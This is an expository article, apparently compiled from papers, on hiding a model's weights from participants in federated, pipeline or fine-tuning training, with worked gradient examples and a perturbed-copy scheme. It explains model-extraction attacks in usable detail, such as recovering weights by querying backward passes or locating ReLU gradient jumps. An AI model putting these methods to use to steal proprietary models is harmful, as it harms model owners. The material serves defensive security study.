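# Keeping a Model Secret from the Participants Who Help Train It

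## What a participant must know to compute a gradient

A neural network is a chain of simple functions whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights. Training is the search for good weights. The trainer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one with a single number, the loss, and works out how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The list of those rates is the gradient. The trainer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with other examples.

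Who may see a model's weights becomes a question when several parties share the training, rather than one organisation owning the weights, the data and the machines. A good model is expensive to train and costs next to nothing to copy, so its owner, or the group that paid for it, may want to keep it from the people who help train it. An insider is a party that takes part in training with permission and may try to learn more about the model than the owner intended. Because gradients depend on the weights, the owner must give the insider's machine something that runs forward and backward correctly. How much this must reveal about the model depends on which part of the computation the insider performs.

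### Three ways of dividing the work

In federated learning the data stay where they are and the model travels. A server, the party that owns or coordinates the model, sends all the weights to a group of clients, and each client computes gradients on its own data and sends them back. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *An Accuracy-Lossless Perturbation Method for Defending Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, write the server's update as

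W ← W − η Σₖ (|Dₖ| / |D|) ∇F(W, Dₖ)

where Dₖ is the data of client k, D all the data together, ∇F(W, Dₖ) the average gradient over client k's data, and η the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Clients with more data count for more. Their example is an insurance company whose headquarters trains a model of customer behaviour with subsidiaries that compete and distrust one another. The records stay with each subsidiary, although an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from gradients, as Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The model has no such shelter, since every client receives a complete copy in every round.

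Pipeline training splits a model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and each participant holds one stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for volunteers who lend computers over the internet, with several replicas of each stage so that the run survives when somebody leaves. A participant communicates only with its neighbours, sending activations (the outputs of a layer for a given input) forward and the gradients of the loss with respect to activations backward. The paper cites a public run from 2025 that trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters in stages. It also describes an earlier volunteer effort in which every participant held all the weights. That effort took 22 days on consumer hardware to do a job that would have occupied a standard server with eight graphics processors for more than three months.

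The remaining setting has only two parties. A vendor owns a trained model, and a customer, such as a hospital or a bank, owns records on which it would like to fine-tune the model (train it a little further). The law may forbid the customer to release the records, and the vendor does not want to ship weights that the customer could keep using after the contract ends. Yet the gradient depends on both the weights and the records, so they must be combined somewhere to compute it. Importantly, the customer often wants to change only a small part of the model.

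### One layer, forward and backward

Most of the weights in a modern network are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and returns y = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. Each output is yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. Computing y is the forward pass, and whoever runs it needs W and x.

The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input. Suppose the holder of the layer has received δ, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, with one number δᵢ for each output yᵢ. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies xⱼ and influences yᵢ alone, so the loss changes with it at the rate δᵢxⱼ. Collecting these products into a matrix gives

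gradient for W = δxᵀ

which is the incoming gradient times x transposed. An input xⱼ, on the other hand, reaches every output, and its influence on the loss is the sum of Wᵢⱼδᵢ over all i. Hence

gradient for x = Wᵀδ

and the layer below takes this as its own incoming gradient.

The first formula does not contain W, so a party that received x and δ from others could compute the weight gradient without seeing the weights. But someone must compute the x for the next layer up, which requires W, and the δ for the next layer down, which requires Wᵀ. Whoever passes gradients through a layer must therefore hold W or something equivalent to it.

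Freezing a layer (leaving its weights unchanged during training) does not remove this requirement, because the gradient must still pass through it to reach the layers below. If the customer trains only the last layer, the vendor can run all the layers below it and send the customer the resulting activations, and no gradient has to go back to the vendor. If the customer trains a layer near the input, the gradient must pass through all the layers above it, and one of the two parties must hold those layers.

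Hiding W behind an interface does not help much either, at least for a single linear layer. Suppose the customer can submit any δ and receive Wᵀδ. Submitting δ = (1, 0, …, 0) returns the first row of W, and (0, 1, 0, …, 0) returns the second, so the customer can recover all of W in n queries if the layer has n outputs.

Nonlinear functions separate the linear layers, which would otherwise be equivalent to a single matrix. The most common one in the work on secret models is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the backward pass, ReLU leaves δᵢ unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere, so the participant must also know which units were active. The party that computes the loss needs the network's output and the correct answer.

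### A network small enough to do by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden units with ReLU activation, and one linear output. The hidden-layer weights are W₁ = [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]] and the output weights are W₂ = [2, −1]. The input is x = (1, 2), the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

In the forward pass, W₁x = (1, 1.5). Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the hidden activations are h = (1, 1.5). The output is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 0.5. It misses the target by 0.5, so the loss is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

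Backward, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Multiplying by the hidden activations gives the gradient for W₂:

−0.5 × [1, 1.5] = [−0.5, −0.75]

To go further down one needs W₂ itself. The gradient for the hidden activations is W₂ᵀ × (−0.5) = (−1, 0.5), and ReLU passes both entries, because both units were active. Multiplying each entry by the input (1, 2) gives the gradient for W₁:

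[[−1, −2], [0.5, 1]]

A negative entry means that raising the weight lowers the loss. For example, raising the first weight of W₂ from 2 to 2.01 changes the output to 0.51 and the loss to about 0.1200. The loss drops by roughly 0.005, which matches the gradient of −0.5 multiplied by the change of 0.01.

### Different weights, same function

The phrase "something equivalent to it" matters because many different sets of weights compute the same function. A participant can therefore hold an equivalent set without ever seeing the owner's. All the methods that keep gradients exact rely on this.

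The simplest case for ReLU networks relies on ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) uses this to rescale a network one hidden unit at a time. Multiplying all the weights that enter a unit by c and dividing all the weights that leave it by c keeps the network's output the same for every input. In the small network above, setting c = 2 for the first hidden unit doubles its incoming weights from [1, 0] to [2, 0] and halves its outgoing weight from 2 to 1.

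| | Original weights | First hidden unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | [[1, 0], [0.5, 0.5]] | [[2, 0], [0.5, 0.5]] |
| W₂ | [2, −1] | [1, −1] |
| Hidden activations | (1, 1.5) | (2, 1.5) |
| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Gradient for W₁ | [[−1, −2], [0.5, 1]] | [[−0.5, −1], [0.5, 1]] |
| Gradient for W₂ | [−0.5, −0.75] | [−1, −0.75] |
| Output after one step, η = 0.01 | 0.641 | 0.581 |

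The rescaled network has the same output and loss as the original, but different gradients. Doubling a weight halves its gradient, and halving a weight doubles its gradient. This inverse scaling follows from the chain rule and holds for every c. (Neyshabur and colleagues' proof of their Theorem 4.1 mistakenly treats the two gradients as equal, but their conclusion still holds once the missing division by c is restored.) Anyone who knows c can undo the distortion exactly, but someone who doesn't and simply trains on the rescaled weights gets a different model after a single step, as the last row shows. The rescaled incoming weight, 2, moves by 0.005, which is 0.0025 in the original units, compared with 0.01 in the original network. In those units, the outgoing weight moves four times too far.

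Larger factors cause severe damage. Neyshabur and colleagues trained image classifiers with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each. To create an unbalanced starting point, they picked 2,000 hidden units at random and rescaled each by ten times a random factor. This left the starting function unchanged, but stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) and AdaGrad, a relative of the Adam optimizer, did so much worse that in many cases their error curves fell outside the plots. A secrecy method must therefore do more than preserve the function. It must deliver *correct gradient flow*, meaning that the update finally applied to the model equals the one that unprotected training would have applied, up to rounding.

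A change of weights that leaves the outputs the same is a function-preserving change, and rescaling is only one sort. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue the others. In any layer whose units all apply the same activation function, one may reorder the units together with their weights. A network with tanh in place of ReLU allows a flip of sign on both sides of a unit but no rescaling. Two linear layers with nothing between them allow far more, because any invertible matrix g can go into one layer and its inverse into the other: W₂g⁻¹ · gW₁ = W₂W₁. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain such pairs inside every attention head, between the query and key matrices and again between the value and output matrices. (Models that rotate queries and keys according to position in the text, as many now do, allow fewer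 changes in the query–key pair.)

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish changes that preserve the model's output for every possible input from weaker ones that preserve it only for a given batch of data, or only on average over a distribution. The weaker kinds are of little use to a server whose clients hold private data, because the server does not know the inputs on which the copy must agree with the original.

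An owner can hide less by rescaling than the infinite number of equivalent copies suggests. For MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the network of Neyshabur and colleagues has 784 inputs, 10 outputs and about 19 million weights, but rescaling offers only one free factor per hidden unit, or 8,000 in all. Rescaling also does not change the ratios between the weights that enter a unit in the first layer. For example, the second hidden unit of the small network has input weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which remain equal in every rescaled copy.

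Theoretical results also suggest that a network's function largely determines its weights. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, the function fixes the weights up to reordering and sign flips. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, it fixes them up to reordering and positive rescaling, except in the degenerate case where two units switch on and off along the same boundary. In deeper ReLU networks, the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function. For example, a unit that is never active can have many different weights. But wide networks seem to allow less of this variation, and an owner can hardly rely on it. A participant who holds a complete set of equivalent weights also has a working model, even if those weights differ from the owner's.

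### What the optimizer does with the gradient

The gradient gives a direction and a rate, which the optimizer turns into a change of weights. Some secrecy methods work only with certain optimizers.

Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient G times the learning rate η from the weights W, W ← W − ηG, and stores nothing between steps. Momentum keeps a running blend of past and present gradients, m ← αm + βG, and uses m in place of G, which smooths out the noise of individual batches. Adam also keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and moves each weight by roughly ηm/√v, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

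If the owner changes the participant's copy of the model during training, the optimizer's stored values still correspond to the old copy. The momentum m can be corrected because it is a sum of gradients and follows the same rule as they do. Long and colleagues multiply the weights W by an invertible matrix T, so that W becomes WT. They derive that the gradient G becomes GT⁻ᵀ (G times the transposed inverse of T), and m needs the same correction. If T is orthogonal, its inverse is its transpose, so T⁻ᵀ equals T and gradients change exactly as the weights do.

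Adam's v is harder to correct. If the weights are only rescaled, one can divide v by c² wherever a weight was multiplied by c. If a matrix mixes units, the stored v is not enough to compute the new one, because squaring removes the signs of the gradients. For example, suppose two weights have gradients (1, 1) in one case and (1, −1) in another. The squares are (1, 1) in both cases. Replacing the weights with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, changes the gradients to (√2, 0) in the first case and (0, √2) in the second. The squares are then (2, 0) and (0, 2), and someone who has stored only (1, 1) cannot tell which is right. For this reason, Long and colleagues use only optimizers without a v.

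Another option is to use an optimizer that rescaling does not affect. Path-SGD, proposed by Neyshabur and colleagues, divides each weight's gradient by a quantity computed from the other weights along every path through that connection, which cancels the factor c. In their experiments, it gave the same curves from the balanced and the unbalanced start. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) lists several later optimizers of this kind, along with others that take an ordinary step and then move the weights to a better-placed equivalent set. These optimizers are meant to make training faster or better, not to keep the model secret.

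Whether Adam's memory is an obstacle depends on who runs the optimizer. In Yang and colleagues' federated scheme, the clients return gradients and the server applies the update. If the server can recover the true gradients, it can use any optimizer, including Adam, because m and v stay on its machine. In a pipeline, each participant updates its own stage and keeps the optimizer's memory beside the altered weights, so the choice of optimizer is part of the secrecy method.

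## Deciding what must stay secret, and from whom

An owner who wants to stop competitors from selling the same service has a different problem from one who wants to stop clients from reconstructing each other's records. Both would say that they want to keep the model secret, but a method that helps one of them may do nothing for the other. Whoever designs the pipeline should therefore work through four steps before choosing a method:

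1. List everything a participant could learn, with the harm that would follow. Cross out whatever would do no harm.
2. List the participants. For each, note which values it sees, which it may choose, and whether it could join forces with others or return under another name.
3. For each secret and each participant that remain, choose a measurement and the result that would count as failure.
4. Look for a method that covers those pairs.

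### Five things to hide

The exact weights are the obvious candidate, although a thief who only wants to run or sell the model can make do with an equivalent set. In federated learning they also give away something about the other clients. Suppose a client receives W in one round and W′ in the next, and knows the learning rate. By the server's update rule,

(W − W′) / η = Σₖ (|Dₖ| / |D|) ∇F(W, Dₖ)

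so the client can subtract its own share and keep the weighted sum of everybody else's gradients. With only two clients, this is the other client's gradient times a constant. Yang and colleagues hide the true weights for this reason. They want to protect the clients' records, and the model's value as property plays no part in their threat model.

For a commercial owner, the model's function usually matters more than its particular weights. The function is the ability to turn inputs into the model's outputs, which a different set of weights could also provide. Long and colleagues argue that volunteers can afford a large training run only if they can later charge for use of the model. A participant who can run the model elsewhere can undercut them because that participant has no training costs to recover.

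Gradients with respect to inputs show how the output would change if each part of the input changed a little. A fraudster who has these gradients for a bank's fraud filter knows which details of a transaction to alter to get it approved. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Even without gradients, an adversary can practise offline on a leaked fraud or spam filter by trial and error, as *Citadel* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) points out, and the filter's owner never sees the failed attempts.

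The architecture and the training recipe may also be worth hiding. Zhang and colleagues count the choice of optimizer, the learning rate schedule and the way gradients are handled among a model owner's intellectual property. Finding a good combination takes expertise, and a competitor who can see it can skip the experiments. In Long and colleagues' scheme, however, the code, the data and the architecture can all be public, because a copycat would still have to pay for the training.

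The last item is the other participants' data. In membership inference, a client works out whether a certain person's record was used to train the model. If cancer clinics built the model and the record was used, the client learns that the person was a patient at one of them. A reconstruction attack goes further and recovers features of the record.

### Four kinds of insider

Cryptographers call the mildest kind of insider honest but curious. It follows the protocol and returns correct results, but it may record every value it receives and analyse them for as long as it likes. Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume clients of this kind.

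An insider may also send false values. The row-by-row attack on a linear layer in the previous section requires this, since real training would hardly ever produce the gradients the attacker submits. A proof of secrecy against honest-but-curious participants does not cover that attack. Zhang and colleagues defend the honest-but-curious assumption by saying that data owners have no incentive to hinder the training. This is a fair reason not to expect sabotage, but a participant has an obvious incentive to send false values if doing so reveals the weights, and this may not disrupt the training.

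Members of a coalition pool what they have seen. Zhang and colleagues expect data owners to do this, which might let them obtain the model and the training method and then do without the model owner. Anyone proposing a method that divides a secret into pieces should therefore state how many holders must cooperate to recover all of it.

The fourth insider leaves and rejoins under new names, which is known as a Sybil attack. Long and colleagues give a formula for its chances in a pipeline that assigns places at random and has no further protection. With S stages, R replicas of each, a share p of the computers in the attacker's hands and T rounds of assignment, the probability of having held every stage at some time is

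[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

If a model is split into ten stages with five replicas each, an attacker with 1% of the computers has about a 5% chance of holding a given stage in any one round and less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of holding all ten. After a hundred rounds, the attacker has about a 94% chance of having copied all ten.

It helps to list the channels through which each insider can get information. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by whether they use queries, data, gradients or side channels (unintended traces of the computation, such as its timing). An ordinary customer can query the model and may have some data. A participant in training often sees gradients as well, and can also observe side channels if the secret computation runs on the participant's own machine.

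### Hiding the weights is not hiding the function

A client who receives a rescaled network, like the one in the previous section, has a working model without the owner's weights. To get unscaled weights of its own, the client can use distillation, which means running the copy on many inputs, recording the outputs, and training a new network to reproduce them. Distillation doesn't require the secret scaling factors, and the new network can have a different architecture.

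Changing the weights cannot protect the function if the participant still holds a complete network that gives correct outputs. An owner who wants to protect the function must withhold part of the network, distort the outputs in a way that only the owner can undo, or control how often and on what inputs the participant can run it.

A copy can also behave like the original without revealing its weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt small classifiers by combining partly recovered weights with training on the original's predicted labels. In 40 runs on their two smallest targets, the copy chose the same label as the original on 98.9% to 99.9% of 5,000 fresh inputs. When they removed one step's access to the true weights, that step got more of the signs wrong, but the final copies still agreed well with the original. Other steps kept privileged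 access to gradients and hidden activations, so these runs do not show what an outsider could do. Labels cannot determine the weights, because different weights can produce the same labels. For example, multiplying the whole output layer by a positive number leaves every label unchanged.

Distillation from labels alone can also produce a poor copy. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Biswas and colleagues copied two harder targets, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and their copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. Copying is easier when each answer carries more information, and few answers carry more than a gradient.

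### What an input gradient gives away

A linear model with a single output computes f(x) = w·x = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. If xⱼ rises a little, the output changes at the rate wⱼ, so the gradient with respect to the input is

∇ₓ f(x) = w

and a single query, at any input, returns the whole model. A sigmoid function on top, which squeezes the output into the range from 0 to 1, does not help. The gradient is then f(x)(1 − f(x))w, and whoever also sees f(x) can divide by the factor in front.

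Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They had in mind companies that explain a model's decisions to customers by showing which parts of the input mattered, often by means of this very gradient. Their method relies on the fact that such a network is linear wherever the same hidden units are active. The gradient stays constant within each of these regions and jumps at the boundary, where one unit switches on or off. The small network from the previous section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), is enough to show the procedure. Suppose an attacker asks for gradients at three points on a line:

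| Input | Active hidden units | Gradient for the input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | both | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, 2) | second only | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (−3, 2) | neither | (0, 0) |

The gradients in the upper two rows differ by (2, 0), which is the first unit's output weight times its incoming weights, 2 × [1, 0]. The gradients in the lower two rows differ by (−0.5, −0.5), which is the same product for the second unit, −1 × [0.5, 0.5]. The attacker cannot tell 2 × [1, 0] from 1 × [2, 0], but this does not matter because the two are rescaled versions of the same unit.

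The attacker still doesn't know on which side of its boundary each unit is active, because 2·ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(−x₁) cause the same jump at x₁ = 0. The attacker can work this out from ordinary outputs. At (−3, 2), the four possible combinations would give 0, 6, −0.5 and 5.5. The network returns 0, which matches only the first combination, so the attacker now knows the function.

In general, the attacker picks a random line and finds the jumps in the gradient by binary search, halving the interval until it contains only one jump. Milli and colleagues prove that with high probability this recovers a function equal to the original at every input, using O(h log h) queries for h hidden units, where each query returns an output and a gradient. The number of queries does not depend on the input's dimension d. The network has dh + h weights and each gradient contains d numbers, so the attacker needs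 at least about h gradients. With outputs alone, the attacker needs on the order of dh queries. The proof assumes that the network has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and that the units' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others.

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained an imitation to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. With a small convolutional network (a common kind of image classifier) trained on MNIST, the imitation reached 95% accuracy after ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 without gradients. On CIFAR-10 the numbers were 100 and 10,000. For the larger image networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. MEGEX, a later attack that generates its own inputs, shows a similar saving at a much larger scale. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that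 use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report that it reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for a counterpart without gradients. They also object to calling such targets "black boxes". The weights are hidden, but an interface that returns gradients can be nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights.

### From small networks to large ones

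The theorem does not carry over to a large language model. It covers two layers of weights, and Milli and colleagues leave the case of three layers open. It also requires linear independence, which is impossible when a layer has more hidden units than inputs. This is usually true of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately and contain a large share of the weights. These blocks also tend to use smooth activation functions, whose gradients have no jumps to search for.

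Solving for the weights is a greater obstacle than the number of queries required. By the same counting argument, recovering a model with 7.5 billion weights from gradients of 4,096 numbers each would take at least about 1.8 million queries. A participant in a pipeline receives such a gradient for every token (a word or part of a word) in its share of the training text, so it may pass that number within hours.

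Recent work has made progress on recovering weights from outputs, so far on small networks or isolated parts of large ones. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) used outputs alone to recover almost all the weights of ReLU networks with eight hidden layers, where earlier attacks had stalled at the third layer. Each layer had only eight units, and the attacker must know the architecture and see exact 64-bit outputs.

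*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) uses curvature to attack smooth networks, whose slopes have no jumps. For each output of a smooth feed-forward block, the matrix of second derivatives is a weighted sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ, where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j. Different outputs mix the same matrices in different proportions, so an attacker who has several mixtures can try to separate them. From 8,193 queries to a block in a small image transformer, Hasan and Vassilev recovered the directions of the weight vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function (1 would be perfect). They kept these directions, fitted the remaining weights and replaced the original block with the result. The classifier then gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. Rounding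 the outputs or adding noise disrupted the attack until Hasan and Vassilev adjusted the spacing of their queries.

The blocks in most current language models multiply two learned projections of the input, which requires a different method. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, tested one on blocks from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The median error of the recovered function was below 1% when the blocks ran in high-precision arithmetic, although the Llama experiment used only 256 input coordinates. In four lower-precision experiments, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of these experiments recovered every stored weight. Shi and Fu say that deriving a block's responses from the whole model's final outputs "remains unsolved".

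An outsider who sees only final outputs therefore cannot use these block attacks on a complete language model. A participant may be able to, because dividing a model among several parties exposes some of its internal values. If the division isolates a single feed-forward block, and a participant can choose that block's inputs and read its outputs, the participant has the access that Hasan and Vassilev or Shi and Fu assume. Neither attack covers a stage made of several complete transformer layers, which is a harder target, so the designer can influence how exposed the model is by choosing where to divide it.

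### Measuring whether a secret is lost

For a copied function, the usual measure is agreement, the probability that the original M and the copy M′ give the same top answer to a random input x:

Agree(M, M′) = Pr[top answer of M(x) = top answer of M′(x)]

Agreement between the copy and the original differs from accuracy, which compares the copy with the truth. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on as few as 80% of inputs if they err on different inputs. Accuracy is the better measure if the owner fears a competing service, and agreement is better if the owner fears someone, such as a fraudster, who wants to predict this particular model's decisions. Liu and colleagues use a stricter standard, functional equivalence, which requires the copy's numerical outputs to stay within a set relative error of the original's over a stated share of the input space.

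The success rate of an attack on data means little unless it is compared with guessing. In membership inference, guessing is right half the time when the candidates include equal numbers of members and non-members. Yang and colleagues report success rates of about 50% for attacks on their scheme and about 60% for attacks on rival defences. For reconstruction on datasets with ten classes, guessing succeeds about 10% of the time, and they report about 10% for their scheme and roughly 50% for the rivals.

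An average success rate close to guessing can still hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies 1% of the records with certainty and guesses the rest succeeds 50.5% of the time. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask for the share of members that an attack finds while wrongly labeling very few non-members as members. They also ask for a fair baseline, which is the same attacker with the same knowledge and number of queries but without the extra signal. For an insider, the baseline is someone who has the same data and can query the finished model but took no part in the training.

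Neither measure takes account of what the attack costs. Long and colleagues do so with the excludability ratio:

E = C(M′) / C(M)

C(M) is the compute needed to train the model from scratch. C(M′) is the compute an insider needs to obtain a model of equivalent performance, including the compute it uses to take part in the training. Defining "equivalent" requires a measure and a tolerance, such as a difference of at most 0.5 in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. The ratio C(M′)/C(M) is close to 0 if a participant obtains the weights, and 1 if insiders learn nothing useful and must train their own model.

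The definition assumes the best possible attack, which nobody knows, so any measured value is an upper limit that a better attack may lower. The tolerance also matters, since a rival who accepts a slightly worse model may get it with far fewer resources.

### Is a ratio of 0.1 enough?

Long and colleagues think a ratio above 0.1 would very likely keep the model out of reach of individual attackers and coalitions, because even a tenth of the training compute is an enormous amount. They estimate that training a large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a model cost $300 million to train, a ratio of 0.1 would mean the attacker had to spend $30 million, which few individuals could afford.

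The argument depends on the size of the bill, which depends on the training cost as well as the ratio. If the model cost 10,000 dollars to train, the same ratio leaves a bill of 1,000 dollars and deters hardly anyone. The bill also shrinks as compute gets cheaper, even if the ratio stays the same.

The argument is weaker for coalitions. A hundred members could each pay $300,000 of the $30 million and receive a complete copy of the model. Volunteer projects also show that many small contributors can pool large amounts of compute. Long and colleagues can reply that they assume attackers with a very small part of the pool. A coalition with 1% of the pool would need ten times as long as the original run to supply a tenth of its compute. A coalition with 10% could supply that much in the time the original run took.

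A well-funded rival could afford to train such a model itself, but the attack would save it 270 million dollars at a ratio of 0.1, and 120 million even at 0.6, the lowest value that Long and colleagues measured in their own attacks. The price of the attack would not deter this rival, though the prospect of a lawsuit, the trouble of collecting all the stages, or a preference for a model of its own design may. So a designer should compare E × C(M) with the budget of each insider who could not afford to train the model. For insiders who could, the designer should weigh the saving, (1 − E) × C(M), against the insider's risk of getting caught.

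### Matching secrets and insiders to methods

The model's owner can choose from five families of methods. The first sends out a perturbed copy, altered with secret random numbers, and the second splits the model so that nobody holds all of it. The third uses an enclave, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner is not meant to be able to read. The fourth uses an emulator, a compressed stand-in for the secret part of the model. In the fifth, participants compute on encrypted weights or on secret shares, which are random-looking pieces that reveal the weights only when enough holders combine them. The table lists candidates for each pair, with the condition to check first.

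| Secret | Insider | Methods that could suit | Condition to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants' data | Client that follows the protocol | Perturbed copy; encrypted or secret-shared weights; enclave | The client cannot work out the true weights or the others' gradients |
| Exact weights | Client that follows the protocol | Perturbed copy; encrypted or secret-shared weights; enclave | The owner can accept that the client may have a working model |
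| The function | Client that follows the protocol | Encrypted or secret-shared weights; enclave; perturbed copy with distorted outputs | The client cannot undo the distortion |
| The function | Single participant in a pipeline | Splitting | One stage is of little use alone |
| The function | Participant that rejoins under new names | Splitting, with stages that change over time | Stages from different dates do not fit together |
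| The function | Coalition | Encrypted or secret-shared weights; enclave | The coalition is smaller than the number needed to decrypt, or cannot read the enclave |
| The function | Customer that fine-tunes a vendor's model | Emulator; enclave; encrypted or secret-shared weights | The emulator performs much worse than the full model |
| Gradients with respect to inputs | Participant that runs the model on its own machine | Enclave around part of the computation | The participant cannot estimate the missing gradients another way |
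| Architecture and training recipe | Data owners | Enclave that runs the model owner's private code, as Zhang and colleagues propose | Data owners can still inspect the code that handles their records |
| Any of these | Participant that sends false values | Any of the above, with checks on submitted values | The secrecy claim covers inputs and gradients that the participant chooses |

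## Sending participants a perturbed copy and correcting their gradients

In federated learning, the server can keep its weights from the clients by sending them a perturbed copy of the model. The clients run the copy like any other network, but the outputs and gradients they compute are wrong. The server knows the secret random numbers used to perturb the copy, so it can correct the gradients before updating the real model. *Practical and Bilateral Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a first version of this method for hospitals, banks and other organisations with reliable connections. Yang and colleagues presented the revised version at the ACM Web Conference in 2022.

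The server rescales the model's hidden units, which changes the weights but not the output. It also adds an offset to the last layer, which changes the output too.

### Building the copy

At the start of each round, the server draws a random positive number for every hidden unit, then multiplies the unit's incoming weights by it and divides the outgoing weights by it, as in the first section. In a deeper network, a weight from hidden unit j to hidden unit i is therefore multiplied by cᵢ/cⱼ, where cⱼ and cᵢ are the numbers drawn for those units. The server then adds a secret offset r to every weight of the last layer.

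In the small network from the first section, suppose the server draws 2 and 4 for the two hidden units and an offset of 0.1. The copy is then

Ŵ₁ = [[2, 0], [2, 2]]

Ŵ₂ = [2/2 + 0.1, −1/4 + 0.1] = [1.1, −0.15]

For the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are (2, 6), which are the true values (1, 1.5) multiplied by 2 and 4. Let α be the sum of these activations, here 8. Since the offset adds r to every last-layer weight, it adds r times α to the output:

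ŷ = y + rα = 0.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.3

The client can compute α but does not know r. The size of the distortion also varies with the input, because α does. With a target of 1, the true output is 0.5 too low, but the client sees an output that is 0.3 too high, so even the sign of the client's error is wrong.

A network with several outputs has a different offset for each. The server computes each offset as a product γa, sends a to the clients, and keeps γ secret. The first version of the method uses a single γ for all outputs, while the revised version divides the outputs into m groups, each with its own γ.

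### Recovering the true gradient

Write t for the target and e = ŷ − t for the error the client sees. The true output is ŷ − rα, so the true loss is ½(ŷ − rα − t)². Its gradient with respect to the copy's weights is

(e − rα)(∇ŷ − r∇α) = e∇ŷ − r(α∇ŷ + e∇α) + r²α∇α

The first term on the right, e∇ŷ, is the gradient the client gets by ordinary training on the copy. The client can also compute the other two ingredients without knowing r:

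σ = α∇ŷ + e∇α

β = α∇α

It therefore returns three arrays, its own gradient Ĝ together with σ and β, and the server computes

G = R ∘ (Ĝ − rσ + r²β)

where R holds the factor by which the server multiplied each weight, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor R undoes the inverse scaling of the gradients.

For the output layer of the example, α does not depend on the weights, so ∇α and β are zero. The client's gradient is 0.3 × [2, 6] = [0.6, 1.8], and σ is 8 × [2, 6] = [16, 48]. In the hidden layer, raising a weight changes both ŷ and α. Both units are active, so

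∇ŷ = [[1.1, 2.2], [−0.15, −0.3]]

∇α = [[1, 2], [1, 2]]

and σ is 8 times the first array plus 0.3 times the second.

| | Output layer | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Client's gradient Ĝ | [0.6, 1.8] | [[0.33, 0.66], [−0.045, −0.09]] |
| σ | [16, 48] | [[9.1, 18.2], [−0.9, −1.8]] |
| β | [0, 0] | [[8, 16], [8, 16]] |
| Ĝ − 0.1σ + 0.01β | [−1, −3] | [[−0.5, −1], [0.125, 0.25]] |
| Factors R | [1/2, 1/4] | [[2, 2], [4, 4]] |
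| Recovered gradient G | [−0.5, −0.75] | [[−1, −2], [0.5, 1]] |

The last row matches the gradients of the unprotected network exactly.

Because r and R are the same for every record in a round, the client can average Ĝ, σ and β over its batch and send only the averages. With several outputs, the client would have to send a separate σ, as large as the model, for each one. It avoids this by using the openly sent numbers a to combine all the outputs of a group into one array. The server then replaces r² with the sum of the squared offsets. An upload therefore contains m + 2 arrays, compared with one in ordinary federated learning, and each additional secret γ adds another.

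### When the correction is exact

The formula requires a squared-error loss. With that loss, the offset shifts the client's error by rα, which the server can subtract. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, a loss that first converts the outputs into probabilities. Suppose a model has two classes and the distortion adds 1 to the first output. If the true outputs are (0, 0), the probability of the first class rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If they are (3, 0), it rises from 0.95 to 0.98. The same distortion shifts the client's error by 0.23 in one case and 0.03 in the other, and the server cannot correct for this without knowing each record's true outputs.

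If the server asked the client for every record's distorted output and α, calculated the true errors and sent them back, it would reveal the true probabilities that the offset was supposed to hide. A client that knows a record's label can work out those probabilities from the true error.

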